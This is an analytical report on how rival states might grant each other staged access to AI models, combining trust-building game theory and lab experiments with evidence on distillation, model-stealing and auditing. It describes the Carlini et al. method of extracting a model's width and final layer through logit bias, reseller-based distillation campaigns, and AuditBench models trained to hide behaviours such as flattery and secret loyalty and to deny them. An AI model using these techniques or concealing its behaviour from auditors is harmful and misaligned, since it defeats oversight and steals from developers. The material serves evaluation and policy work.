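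The partners may not separate that quickly if they can renegotiate their plan. In *Starting small and renegotiation*, Watson (1999) looks for a plan that passes a strong test of renegotiation. The partners still start small under it, but they separate more slowly. Sovereign states can reopen an agreement whenever they like, so they should probably expect this slower separation.

Similar reasoning applies to information. *Starting small to communicate* (2020) models an adviser who does not know how far the listener's interests conflict with his own. The paper studies one type of equilibrium, which is a pattern of behaviour that neither side gains by abandoning alone. If the conflict could be large, there is only one equilibrium of that type, and in it the stakes rise over time. The adviser is a little like a host at step 0, when it tells the visitor about a model without opening it.

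A small start can also test competence. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, study companies that place a trial order with a firm in a developing country to find out whether it could carry out a large project. Similarly, a visitor at step 1 could show that its team follows security procedures. This matters because an honest but careless visitor might still lose the host's secrets to a third party.

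### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up and are not estimates of any real state's intentions. A host believes with probability 0.5 that the visitor is trustworthy, meaning it will never abuse its access. Otherwise the visitor is an opportunist, which abuses each step with probability 0.5. The host gains 2 from every step that the visitor honours, perhaps because the visitor finds a flaw or the host gets matching access in return. If the visitor abuses a step, the host loses 1 at step 1, 2 at step 2, 6 at step 3 and 18 at step 4.

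Let p be the host's belief that the visitor is trustworthy and L the loss from abuse. The host should open a step only if it expects to gain at least as much as it loses:

2p ≥ L(1 − p), which is the same as p ≥ L / (2 + L)

At step 3, for instance, the host needs a belief of at least 6/8, or 0.75. The rule is cautious because it assumes any opportunist will abuse the step the host is about to open.

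After each step with no detected abuse, the host revises its belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

new p = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Here q is the probability that an opportunist finishes the step without the host detecting any abuse. If the host detects every abuse, q is 0.5.

Suppose there are 800 trustworthy visitors and 800 opportunists. At each step, half of the remaining opportunists abuse their access and the host expels them. After step 1, 800 of the remaining 1,200 visitors are trustworthy, so the host's belief that any one of them is trustworthy rises to 0.67. It rises to 0.80 after step 2 (800 of 1,000) and 0.89 after step 3 (800 of 900), which is slightly below the 0.90 required for step 4.

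Now suppose the host detects only one abuse in five. Of the 400 opportunists that abuse step 1, the host expels 80, and the other 320 carry on with clean records. The chance that an opportunist looks clean is now 0.9, so the host's belief rises only to 0.53 after step 1 and 0.55 after step 2, and the schedule stops before step 3.

| Step | Loss from abuse | Belief needed | Belief if the host detects every abuse | Belief if it detects one in five |
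|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.55 (stop) |
| 4 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.89 (stop) | Not reached |

The visitors behave the same way in both cases, so only the host's tools for detecting abuse determine whether it opens fine-tuning or stops at output probabilities.

Extra rounds can make up for weak detection, but slowly. A host that detects every abuse needs one more clean round at step 3 to reach 0.94 and open step 4. A host that detects one abuse in five needs 11 clean rounds in all before it can open step 3. At Charnock and colleagues' minimum of 20 business days a round, those 11 rounds would take more than ten months.

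A less cautious host might assume that opportunists will also behave half the time at the next step. It would then need a belief of only 0.50 to open step 3 and 0.80 to open step 4. With full detection it would open every step, but with weak detection it would stop before step 4 because its belief would be only 0.58. The stopping point depends on how cautious the host is, but under either rule the schedule stops earlier when detection is weak.

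### The patient opportunist

The opportunists in the example cheat at random, which exposes many of them while the stakes are low. A cleverer one would behave perfectly until step 4 and then take everything. Good conduct at the low-stakes steps would be very weak evidence of trustworthiness, because a patient opportunist and a trustworthy visitor would have the same record.

If all opportunists are patient, the host's belief should stay at 0.50 however many clean rounds it sees. A host that knew this would open steps 1 and 2 but refuse step 3, so the schedule would stop where it did under weak detection, despite perfect behaviour. A host that wrongly expected random cheating would reach a belief of 0.94 after an extra round at step 3, and would open step 4 expecting an average gain of about 0.8. It would actually lose an average of 8 at that step, enough to cancel all its gains from the four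 earlier rounds.

Kydd argues that early stakes should be low, but high enough to tempt a hostile state. In his two-round model, as Yoder and Haynes describe it, two states simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect in each round, and after the first round they see what the other did. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other by defecting while the other cooperates. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are swapped. Either kind gets 0 if both defect and −1 if the other exploits it. First-round payoffs are multiplied by α, the size of the first-round stakes relative to those in the second.

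Let t be each state's initial belief that the other is benign. If t is below 0.5, these payoffs imply that cooperation in the first round can reliably identify a benign state when

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

If the stakes in the first round are too small, a hostile state does better by cooperating then and exploiting the other state in the second round, and if they are too large, a benign state is too afraid to cooperate. The first round has to be worth 50 to 100 percent as much as the second if t is 0.25, and 20 to 25 percent as much if t is 0.1. There is a suitable range however low the initial trust is, which is why Kydd thinks two benign states can always find a way to reassure each other.

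The schedule in the worked example does badly by this standard because its large final prize gives opportunists a reason to behave well at every earlier step. Suppose an opportunist gains from abuse exactly what the host loses, and the host detects every abuse and then ends the schedule. At step 3, the opportunist can take 6 now or wait for a chance at 18. It does better to wait if it thinks the chance that the host will open step 4 is more than one in three. At step 1, where it can take only 1, it does better to wait if it thinks that chance is more than one in eighteen.

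The parties could make the final step less valuable to abuse. If no copy of the weights could leave the host's machines, abuse of step 4 might be worth 7 instead of 18. An opportunist at step 3 would then abuse that step for a gain of 6 unless it was at least 86 percent sure of reaching step 4. The host would also need a belief of only 0.78 to open step 4, and it would reach that level after three clean steps if opportunists did cheat at random. The same problem would remain on a smaller scale between step 2, where abuse is worth 2, and step 3.

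Choosing the stakes better can only help so much, because the host has to offer something worth stealing at every step, and some opportunists will steal it. Query access to a model with its cyber safeguards switched off would be a real temptation, but a host might not be willing to risk that much to learn about its rival.

The host must also guess what the rival's temptation is. Kydd's model shows that suitable stakes exist, but states would still have to find them. When trust is low the range is narrow, and a host doesn't know how much its rival would gain by distilling its model. A rival that could train a good model without help might ignore a chance that a weaker one would seize. (Yoder and Haynes also tested the model on people, and found that even the most credible signals left them quite uncertain about each other.)

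Poor detection undermines the answer in a different way. If the host detects one abuse in five, an opportunist that takes the 6 at step 3 still has an 80 percent chance of keeping a clean record. It has little reason to wait, so it probably cheats early, as the theory requires. But the host usually doesn't notice, so it learns almost nothing.

Finally, each state's aims are fixed in the model. In practice, a visitor that intends to keep the terms at step 1 may have a new leader or be in a new war by step 4, and the early steps, whatever their stakes, cannot reveal a decision that its government has not yet made.

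### Moves that cannot be taken back

A host may not need to know what kind of visitor it has if it can give the visitor a reason to behave well. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* reports online experiments in which one person repeatedly relied on another. The smaller the stakes at the start, the stronger the second person's incentive to protect a good reputation. That fits the objection, because it means people behave well at low stakes partly for selfish reasons. But the person relying on them still earned more when the stakes started small than when they were equal throughout. A host can therefore benefit even from an opportunist for as long as the opportunist keeps behaving well.

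*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) shows how much two players can cooperate when both are known to be selfish. In each period, both players choose a level of cooperation at the same time. Cooperating in itself leaves a player worse off and benefits the other. Neither player can ever lower its level, but either can refuse to raise it. The paper gives disarmament as an approximate example, because states may find it difficult to rebuild complex weapons they have destroyed.

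Players in this model cannot reverse their moves, so they cannot punish cheating by cooperating less. They can only withhold a further increase in cooperation that they had promised. If both moved straight to full cooperation, they would have no increase left to withhold, and each would do better by letting the other move alone. They therefore have to move gradually, a point that Lockwood and Thomas trace back to Schelling.

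In one of their examples, a player's payoff is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own. Full cooperation, the level that is best for both together, is 1. If the players value each period's payoff at 80 percent of the one before, the best they can do is to start at 0.40 and then move to 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59. Their cooperation keeps rising toward 0.80 but never reaches it. Near full cooperation, another joint increase would bring the players almost nothing, while each could still gain a worthwhile amount by refusing to make its own increase.

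More patient players get closer to 1. In a variant where costs and benefits rise linearly, patient players approach full cooperation, but players below a certain level of patience do not cooperate at all. A government that expects to lose power soon, or that thinks the AI race will end within a year, might fall below that level.

The increases in this example shrink, while the steps in the running schedule grow more dangerous. Lockwood and Thomas's result suggests making large, irreversible moves early, while there is still plenty of promised access to lose. But a host that is still unsure of its visitor has good reason to delay them. The two theories therefore conflict on when to share a copy of the weights, which is irreversible and would be very damaging to lose. Leaving the copy out of the schedule avoids this conflict.

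A fixed final step undermines the schedule even if that step is small. Once the parties know that no further access will follow, neither can offer future access as a reward for cooperating, and each gains by taking the other's last concession without making its own. If both expect the final step to fail, the step before it effectively becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies there. Two states could avoid this by agreeing to repeat the tests for every new generation of models, with no end date. A visiting state that cheated on one generation would then lose access to the next.

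Lockwood and Thomas also considered players who can take back a little of their cooperation. This makes cheating more profitable, because a cheat can cut its contribution as well as refuse to raise it, but it also makes punishment harsher. They found that the harsher punishment outweighs the added profit from cheating when the reversible part is small, so a little reversibility allows more cooperation. If the players are patient enough, they can cooperate fully from the start.

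Even at the deepest step, the host has a reason to keep the model on its own computers, because it can then punish the visitor by shutting off access. Once the visitor has a working copy, the host can punish the visitor only by withholding other things, such as access to the next model.

Lockwood and Thomas's model leaves out two difficulties that rival states would face. It treats the players as identical, which they call somewhat restrictive, but a state with weaker AI models has less to give and more to learn. It also assumes that each player can see everything the other has done. If a visiting state secretly trained its own AI model on the host's answers, the host would see no reason to withhold the next step.

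## Laboratory games on gradual trust-building

The formal models assume players who calculate well and know what the game is worth to them. Psychologists and economists have tested gradual trust-building on real people, mostly students playing anonymously for points or small sums of money. Starting small helped in some games and hurt in others, depending mainly on how much players stood to lose and how many partners were trustworthy.

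### GRIT against a scripted opponent

Most tests of Osgood's strategy used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but each earns more if both cooperate than if both defect. The opponent is often a script, so researchers can change one rule of the strategy while holding the others fixed.

Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick tested GRIT in 1968 with a prisoner's dilemma presented as an arms race. Ten years later Svenn Lindskold, who ran many such games himself, reviewed the research in *Psychological Bulletin* and concluded that it broadly supported Osgood. Announcing a cooperative move in advance tended to make the other player more cooperative, as long as the announcements proved honest.

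A related game tested whether promises work better when they come from an opponent who has already retaliated. The subject first penalized a scripted opponent, which responded with an equal penalty, a penalty of 20 or 5 points, or none. The opponent then repeatedly promised to cooperate and kept its promises. At first, subjects who had received an equal penalty cooperated more than those who had received a 20-point or 5-point penalty. This difference faded, probably because the script kept cooperating even when the subject exploited it. Promises from opponents that had never retaliated were not significantly less effective than promises from those that had retaliated equally.

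Honest announcements can therefore get cooperation started, but they may not sustain it if cheating has no consequences, so states have reason to agree on triggers before the first query. The scripted opponents also had an advantage over governments because they could not change plans between the promise and the move.

### Two players and rising stakes

Economists have asked whether the stakes themselves should rise. In *Incremental approaches to establishing trust*, Kurzban, Rigdon and Wilson (2008) used an investment game in which one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to return. In one version, the first player could start with small investments and increase them over time. The other versions had a single investment, a series that could only shrink, or a series with no restrictions.

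Kurzban and colleagues describe their results as mixed. Players generally cooperated more when they invested repeatedly than when they invested once, and those who had the choice seemed to prefer building trust gradually. These results are stronger evidence that people find gradualism natural than that rising stakes work better than other kinds of repeated dealing.

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) fixed the total stakes to isolate the effect of how they were split between rounds. Two strangers played a prisoner's dilemma twice. In each round, a player could keep a set number of tokens or give the other player three times as many. With 4 tokens, the players got 12 each if both gave and 4 each if both kept. If only one gave, the giver got nothing and the other player got 16. The token numbers for the two rounds always added up to 10, so a smaller first round meant a larger second one.

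In each of five sessions, 22 people played 20 of these games, always with a new partner, while a computer randomly split the stakes between the two rounds. Joint earnings were highest when about a third of the stakes came in the first round and the rest in the second. Cooperation was still low in high-stakes rounds, so starting small raised earnings without removing the temptation to defect at the end.

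In a follow-up experiment, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018, *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*) let players choose the split themselves. In three more sessions of 22 people, both players proposed a split and the computer picked one of the proposals. Average earnings were highest with 40 percent in the first round and 60 percent in the second, whether the players or the computer chose, and players moved towards that split as they gained experience. They earned significantly more from it when they had chosen it themselves.

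Andreoni and colleagues do not settle on a reason for this last result, though they wonder whether it helps to recognise that a partner understands the strategy. If the effect carries over to states, a schedule that two governments negotiate would do better than an identical one from a mediator. But all eight sessions took place at the University of Wisconsin in a single semester, so the follow-up does not independently replicate the best split. The paper cites two experiments from 2016 that give some outside support, since rising stakes helped players in other types of game.

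In these experiments, the best second round was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first. In the worked example, the invented losses tripled at each of the last two steps. Nobody can compare the stakes of fine-tuning and output probabilities that precisely, but a host that suspects a large jump could add an intermediate step, such as fine-tuning only on examples both sides have approved.

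### Four players who must all contribute

In July 2010, an experiment at Renmin University of China in Beijing tested the effect of how quickly stakes increase. The 256 participants, mostly students, played in 64 groups of four. In every round, each player had 20 points and could either put that round's fixed stake into a common pool or put in nothing. If all four contributed, each got back double the stake. If anyone held back, the players who had contributed lost their stake.

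Players could not communicate. After each round they learned only whether all four had contributed, and they did not know what later stakes would be. The researchers assigned 18 groups to each of three patterns of stakes, which were identical from round 7 on. (In two of the 18 sessions, the highest stake was 12 points instead of 14.)

| Pattern | Stakes in rounds 1–6 | Stake in rounds 7–12 | Groups succeeding in round 7 | Groups succeeding in round 12 |
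|---|---|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 14 | 14 | 3 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Sudden jump | 2 | 14 | 6 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Gradual rise | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 14 | 12 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

The remaining ten groups faced high stakes from the start but received a larger fee for attending, and three of them succeeded in round 7. This result helped rule out the possibility that the gradual groups did better only because they had earned more by then.

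About 70 percent of groups on both low-starting patterns succeeded in the first six rounds. When the stake then jumped from 2 to 14, fewer than half of the groups that had just succeeded did so again, so a small start alone was not enough. However, the evidence against a sudden jump is weaker than the evidence against starting high. Across rounds 7 to 12, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the gradual and sudden patterns about 6 percent of the time.

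Groups that failed rarely recovered. In any round, fewer than one in five of the groups that had just failed went on to succeed, and often none did. Trust also carried over only briefly to new partners. When the researchers reshuffled everyone into new groups, 86 percent of players from the gradual pattern contributed in the first round, compared with 74 percent of the others, but the difference disappeared after one round with partners who did not all contribute. Trust between two delegations that have worked well together may likewise not survive a change of staff.

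This experiment is a limited guide to model access because nobody could gain by cheating. A player who expected the other three to contribute always earned more by contributing too, and held back only for fear that someone else would hold back. Two states exchanging test methods might be in that position if both want the exchange and each merely doubts that the other will deliver. Once a visitor can profit from distilling the host's model, the game is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

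### When starting small did worse

The most thorough evidence against gradualism comes from *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021), an experiment with 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. In each round, a sender chose how far to trust a receiver, who then either honoured the trust or kept most of the money. The experiment compared games that allowed the sender to start small with otherwise identical games in which trust was all or nothing. After each round the pair had a 75 percent chance of playing another, so they could expect to play four rounds on average.

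In the basic version, a sender who refused to trust got 24 points a round. Full trust earned the sender 56 points if the receiver honoured it and nothing if not. Low trust earned 32 points if honoured and 20 if not, so a sender could test a receiver by risking only 4 of those 24 points. One of the eight receivers in each session was a computer that always honoured trust, and everyone knew this.

These numbers show when a leap is worth the risk. Over four rounds, refusing to trust earns 96 points on average. Full trust earns 224 with a receiver who always honours it. With one who cheats at once, it earns 72, which is nothing in the first round and 24 in each of the next three. If m is the share of receivers who always honour trust, the leap breaks even when

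224m + 72(1 − m) = 96

which gives m = 0.16. If more than 16 percent of receivers are trustworthy, a sender without the option of a small start should trust fully from the beginning.

Kartal and colleagues ran four versions of the game with different payoffs and receivers. They scored the joint earnings in each version on a scale where 0 is what the players would earn with no trust and 1 is what they would earn with full cooperation throughout.

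| Version | Trustworthy share at which a leap breaks even | Score with gradual trust | Score with all-or-nothing trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 16% | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Larger loss from betrayal | 26% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Smaller gain from trust | 33% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Smaller gain, and three of eight receivers always cheat | 33% | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant. In the basic version, enough receivers honoured full trust to make offering it immediately worthwhile, so senders mostly wasted the rounds they spent on testing. Gradualism helped only where the returns to trust were low and computers that always cheated made up three-eighths of the receivers. Most senders there refused to offer full trust immediately, but starting small at least got some of them to trust.

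Rival states probably resemble the last version most closely, because each suspects that the other will cheat, and the loss from a stolen model would be large compared with what one round of testing reveals. This favours a schedule over opening everything at once, but the gain in the experiment was modest. Players who built trust gradually achieved only 13 percent of the improvement over no trust that full cooperation would have brought, though the three cheating computers made full cooperation impossible.

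Many students playing the receiver acted as patient opportunists. They said afterwards that they had honoured low trust to imitate the trustworthy computer, hoping that the sender would trust them with more. In the opening round of the basic version, human receivers honoured low trust 59 percent of the time but high trust only 24 percent.

Receivers tended to honour high trust more often in the all-or-nothing games than in the gradual ones. Kartal and colleagues suggest that frequent testing may signal distrust and discourage otherwise generous people, or that it may make players think harder about their own gain. Signalling distrust should matter less between rivals, who have little goodwill to lose, but thinking about gain could matter more, since an opportunistic state can see from a written schedule exactly how long it must cooperate.

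Other experiments also support a bold start in some conditions. Kartal and colleagues cite a game between employers and workers with a known final round, in which successful relationships had high wages and high effort from the beginning. Offerman and van der Veen (2013) found that in groups where cooperation had already failed, a large subsidy revived it better when introduced all at once than when raised gradually. Two states trying to restart a broken schedule might need one substantial gesture rather than another cautious first step.

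### From students to states

The sums in these games were small, about $3 per person in Beijing and €33 in Vienna and Konstanz. It isn't clear how larger stakes would change the results. Ho and Weigelt (2004), in *Trust among Strangers*, were surprised to find that players became more trusting and more trustworthy as the stakes grew, although they were more reluctant to trust in later stages than in earlier ones. Still, no laboratory can offer a prize comparable to a rival's best model. Governments are also less likely than students to honour trust out of generosity when doing so is against their interests. That makes granting extensive access at the outset riskier and starting small relatively more attractive, but it also makes the schedule less likely to reach its later steps.

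States have two advantages that the players lacked. They can talk to each other, and talking might have helped some of the Beijing groups that never recovered from a single failure. A host that sees a burst of suspicious queries can ask for an explanation before it stops the tests. States also expect to deal with each other for decades, while the games in Vienna and Konstanz had a one-in-four chance of ending after every round. A longer future gives a visitor more to lose by cheating, unless its government thinks that one stolen model would decide the competition.

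Players in the rising-stakes games had reliable information about each other, which is a strong reason not to apply the results to model access between rival states. They learned the outcome of each round before the next began, and nobody could cheat while appearing to cooperate. A host has no such assurance, and a schedule stops earlier when detection is weak, as in the worked example.

Players who cheated also kept the money, but it gave them no advantage in the next round. By contrast, a visitor that copies a model's abilities needs the host less afterwards, so the threat to end access is weaker just when the host wants to use it. The experiments are therefore a fair guide to exchanging test methods, where each side reveals little that the other could use against it, but a poor one to sharing weights.

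## What each access step reveals and gives away

Players in the laboratory games knew the possible payoffs of each choice beforehand, but two states that open their models to each other have to estimate what the visitor would learn and what the host would lose at each step. Researchers have measured parts of both, mostly on open-weight models and commercial products, and neither rises steadily from step 1 to step 4.

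### The argument that queries are not enough

At the start of 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models could do little more than send queries and read summary documents. Casper and colleagues argued that this access was too limited for a rigorous audit. Evaluators can't try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter.

An auditor limited to queries also sees only the combined output of everything behind the interface. After a refusal, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer, which matters because a host can switch off a filter in minutes. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. This is a serious weakness between rivals because the host runs the interface and sees every question the auditor sends.

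Casper and colleagues use flattery to illustrate what access to a model's internals adds. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model gives conservatives and liberals the answers each group wants to hear. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect answers and look for a slant. With access to activations, the auditor can also train a probe to predict the user's politics from them. If no probe can, that is stronger evidence against flattery than many balanced replies, because the model probably has nothing on which to base a slanted answer.

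This argument rested on a survey of existing techniques, not on a direct comparison of auditors with different access. Later in 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* pointed out that queries show how a system will behave in use, work with any model design, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 supported parts of both positions.

### Step 1: what a visitor finds by asking

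The largest comparison so far is by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or holding a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

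With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best sets of tools also used only inputs and outputs, but in each, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the agent to run in bulk. Success rose to 58.0 percent when the target model continued raw text outside the chat format, 53.2 percent when it wrote the user's next message, and 51.6 percent when the agent supplied the opening words of the target's answer. Without the second model, these techniques did no better than chat. Queries can therefore reveal a good deal, but mainly to a visitor that can send many varied ones in unusual formats. Negotiators would have to list those formats in the terms of step 1, since an ordinary chat window does not offer them.

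These rates probably overstate a real visitor's chances. The agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour, whereas a real visitor wouldn't know whether there was anything to find. Success also depended heavily on how the model was trained. When a model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, the agent succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs with the best tool. When it had learned from example conversations, the best tools helped much less, and the gain largely disappeared if the researchers had also used the stronger of their two methods for training the model not to confess. A state that wanted to hide something would presumably choose that combination.

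### Step 1: what the host loses to distillation

A developer can distil a model without access to its weights. To improve its own model's programming, for example, the developer could send a strong model 100,000 coding problems and train on the worked solutions. It can also have the strong model grade the weaker one's attempts and use the grades as a training signal. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

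Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision |
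| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It described resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced each account Anthropic closed. It linked the traffic to the companies through network addresses, payment methods and other account data.

The US government made the same charge on 23 April in a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill to authorise sanctions against those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

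On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI alleged that six Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies called distillation the core of the six companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. According to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*, Anthropic has since reported further distillation attempts by seven Chinese laboratories, all aimed at models it had already released.

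China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation the next day, saying it had no basis in fact or law. National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026) summarises and translates the reply. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of a double standard because American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, but said China was still willing to hold government talks on AI.

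Both sides have an interest in their version. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on chips, and its evidence is largely account data that outsiders can't examine. The three agencies' account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. They allege that DeepSeek took data from GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies date R1 to early 2025. They may mean later versions of V3 and R1.

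How much the companies gained is also uncertain. The agencies describe much shorter development times and lower costs. Kratsios was more cautious, saying the copies don't match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

The agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released only in June 2026. If the accusations are broadly true, letting a rival query a model that is already on sale would add little to the host's losses, since the rival's companies already have its answers. Access to an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards off, would give away more, because the rival cannot get those answers through a reseller.

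Under a schedule, the host knows who is querying its model and can count the queries, which gives it an advantage over a company dealing with 24,000 false accounts. Spread over the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend as a minimum, MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges would come to 650,000 a day, which no evaluator could pass off as testing. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 would come to 7,500 a day, which an automated safety test might well send. A cap on volume can therefore stop the largest campaigns but could still miss a small one aimed at a single valuable skill.

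Distillers and evaluators can send similar queries, so the content of a query doesn't always show which of them sent it. Anthropic looks for distillation by checking for repetitive prompts that arrive in bulk and concentrate on a few abilities. But the best tools in AuditBench also sent prompts in bulk, and a team testing for cyberattack skills has to concentrate on coding. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should see a model's written reasoning even at the lowest level of access, and Anthropic accuses two of the three companies of trying to extract it.

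The agencies advise companies that suspect distillation to alter their models' answers subtly, so that the answers become less useful for training. This defence would ruin an access schedule, because a visitor that received altered answers would unknowingly draw wrong conclusions about the model. The two states would have to ban it during agreed tests and rely on caps instead.

### Step 2: what output probabilities give away

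Output probabilities reduce the number of queries a visitor needs, as in the burglary example. They also guide the search for inputs that break a model's safeguards, because the visitor can see whether a small change in wording made the forbidden answer more likely. Casper and colleagues regard such searches as a slow substitute for gradients, which directly show the most effective change.

The host's loss at this step is unusually well documented. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the width and the final layer of commercial models through their ordinary public interfaces. A model's width is the number of values in the internal list that its last stage works from. The final layer turns that list into one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

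z = W · g

Here h is the width, g is the internal list of h numbers, z is the much longer list of logits, and W is the final layer, a table of weights with one row per token and h columns.

A model with a width of 1 and a vocabulary of three tokens might have a final layer of (1, 2, −1). If the earlier layers produce 3, the logits are (3, 6, −3), and if they produce 5, the logits are (5, 10, −5). A visitor who sees both sets of logits can tell that the width is 1 because one set is a multiple of the other. The visitor also learns the final layer except for its scale, since a layer of (2, 4, −2) would give the same logits if the earlier layers produced 1.5 and 2.5.

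Real models work the same way with larger numbers. In one version of Meta's LLaMA, an internal list of 4,096 numbers produces logits for 32,000 tokens, so every set of logits is a mixture of the same 4,096 columns. Once a visitor has collected 4,096 independent sets, every new set is a mixture of those it already has. The number of independent sets is therefore the width. Rounding makes that number harder to identify, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard method that measures how much the collected data vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop. They estimated a width of 2,047 for an open model whose true width is 2,048. The same calculation also recovers the final layer, but with a larger version of the ambiguity about scale.

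OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, not the full set of logits, but it let users add a bonus to the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers used the bonus to push four unlikely tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with the fifth token, and subtracted the bonus. They repeated this across the vocabulary. With OpenAI's permission, they tried the method on five of its models.

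| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. Providers could also refuse requests that combine the bonus with log-probabilities, or add random noise to the logits, though noise would also make the logits less useful to an honest evaluator.

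The stolen layer is a small part of a model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the layers behind it, because their calculations are nonlinear. They left open whether their method is a greater threat than distillation. A rival state might still value knowing the model's width, which often correlates with the model's total size, and companies tend to keep that size secret.

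For a schedule, the details of the interface deserve more attention than the stolen layer. Carlini and colleagues could recover logits without seeing any probabilities, by adjusting the bonus and watching which token the model picked. Their best version took about 15 times as many queries as the method above. A host that left the bonus switched on at step 1 would therefore give away what step 2 reveals, though the other state would need more queries to get it. Carlini and colleagues also found a way to take readings for many prompts from one long answer, so a host should cap tokens as well as queries.

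### Step 3: what fine-tuning brings out

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that deeper access improves an evaluation. The researchers took Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and applied eight unlearning methods, which train a model further to suppress chosen knowledge, in this case biology that someone could misuse. They then tried to restore that knowledge with five methods that search for effective inputs and six that tamper with the model's activations or weights, including fine-tuning. The table gives the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test for the original model and four of the eight unlearning methods.

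| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The second and third models in the table still had nearly all of this biology knowledge, but a visitor limited to inputs would have concluded that the second had little of it and the third almost none. On 64 of 65 unlearned models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack. On 60, fine-tuning did at least as well as an unpublished input attack from Britain's AI Security Institute. Two of the five input attacks used gradients, which a visitor at step 1 would not have, so the gap between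 steps 1 and 3 may be wider than in these figures.

Fine-tuning therefore gives a visitor reasonable evidence that a model lacks an ability, which queries mostly cannot do. If a determined attempt to train the ability back fails, the model probably doesn't have it. The training has to be brief, or it may teach the model something new. Che and colleagues used at most 128 examples and 16 rounds of weight adjustment, too few to teach a field of biology. Their experiments all used versions of one small model, and larger models may behave differently.

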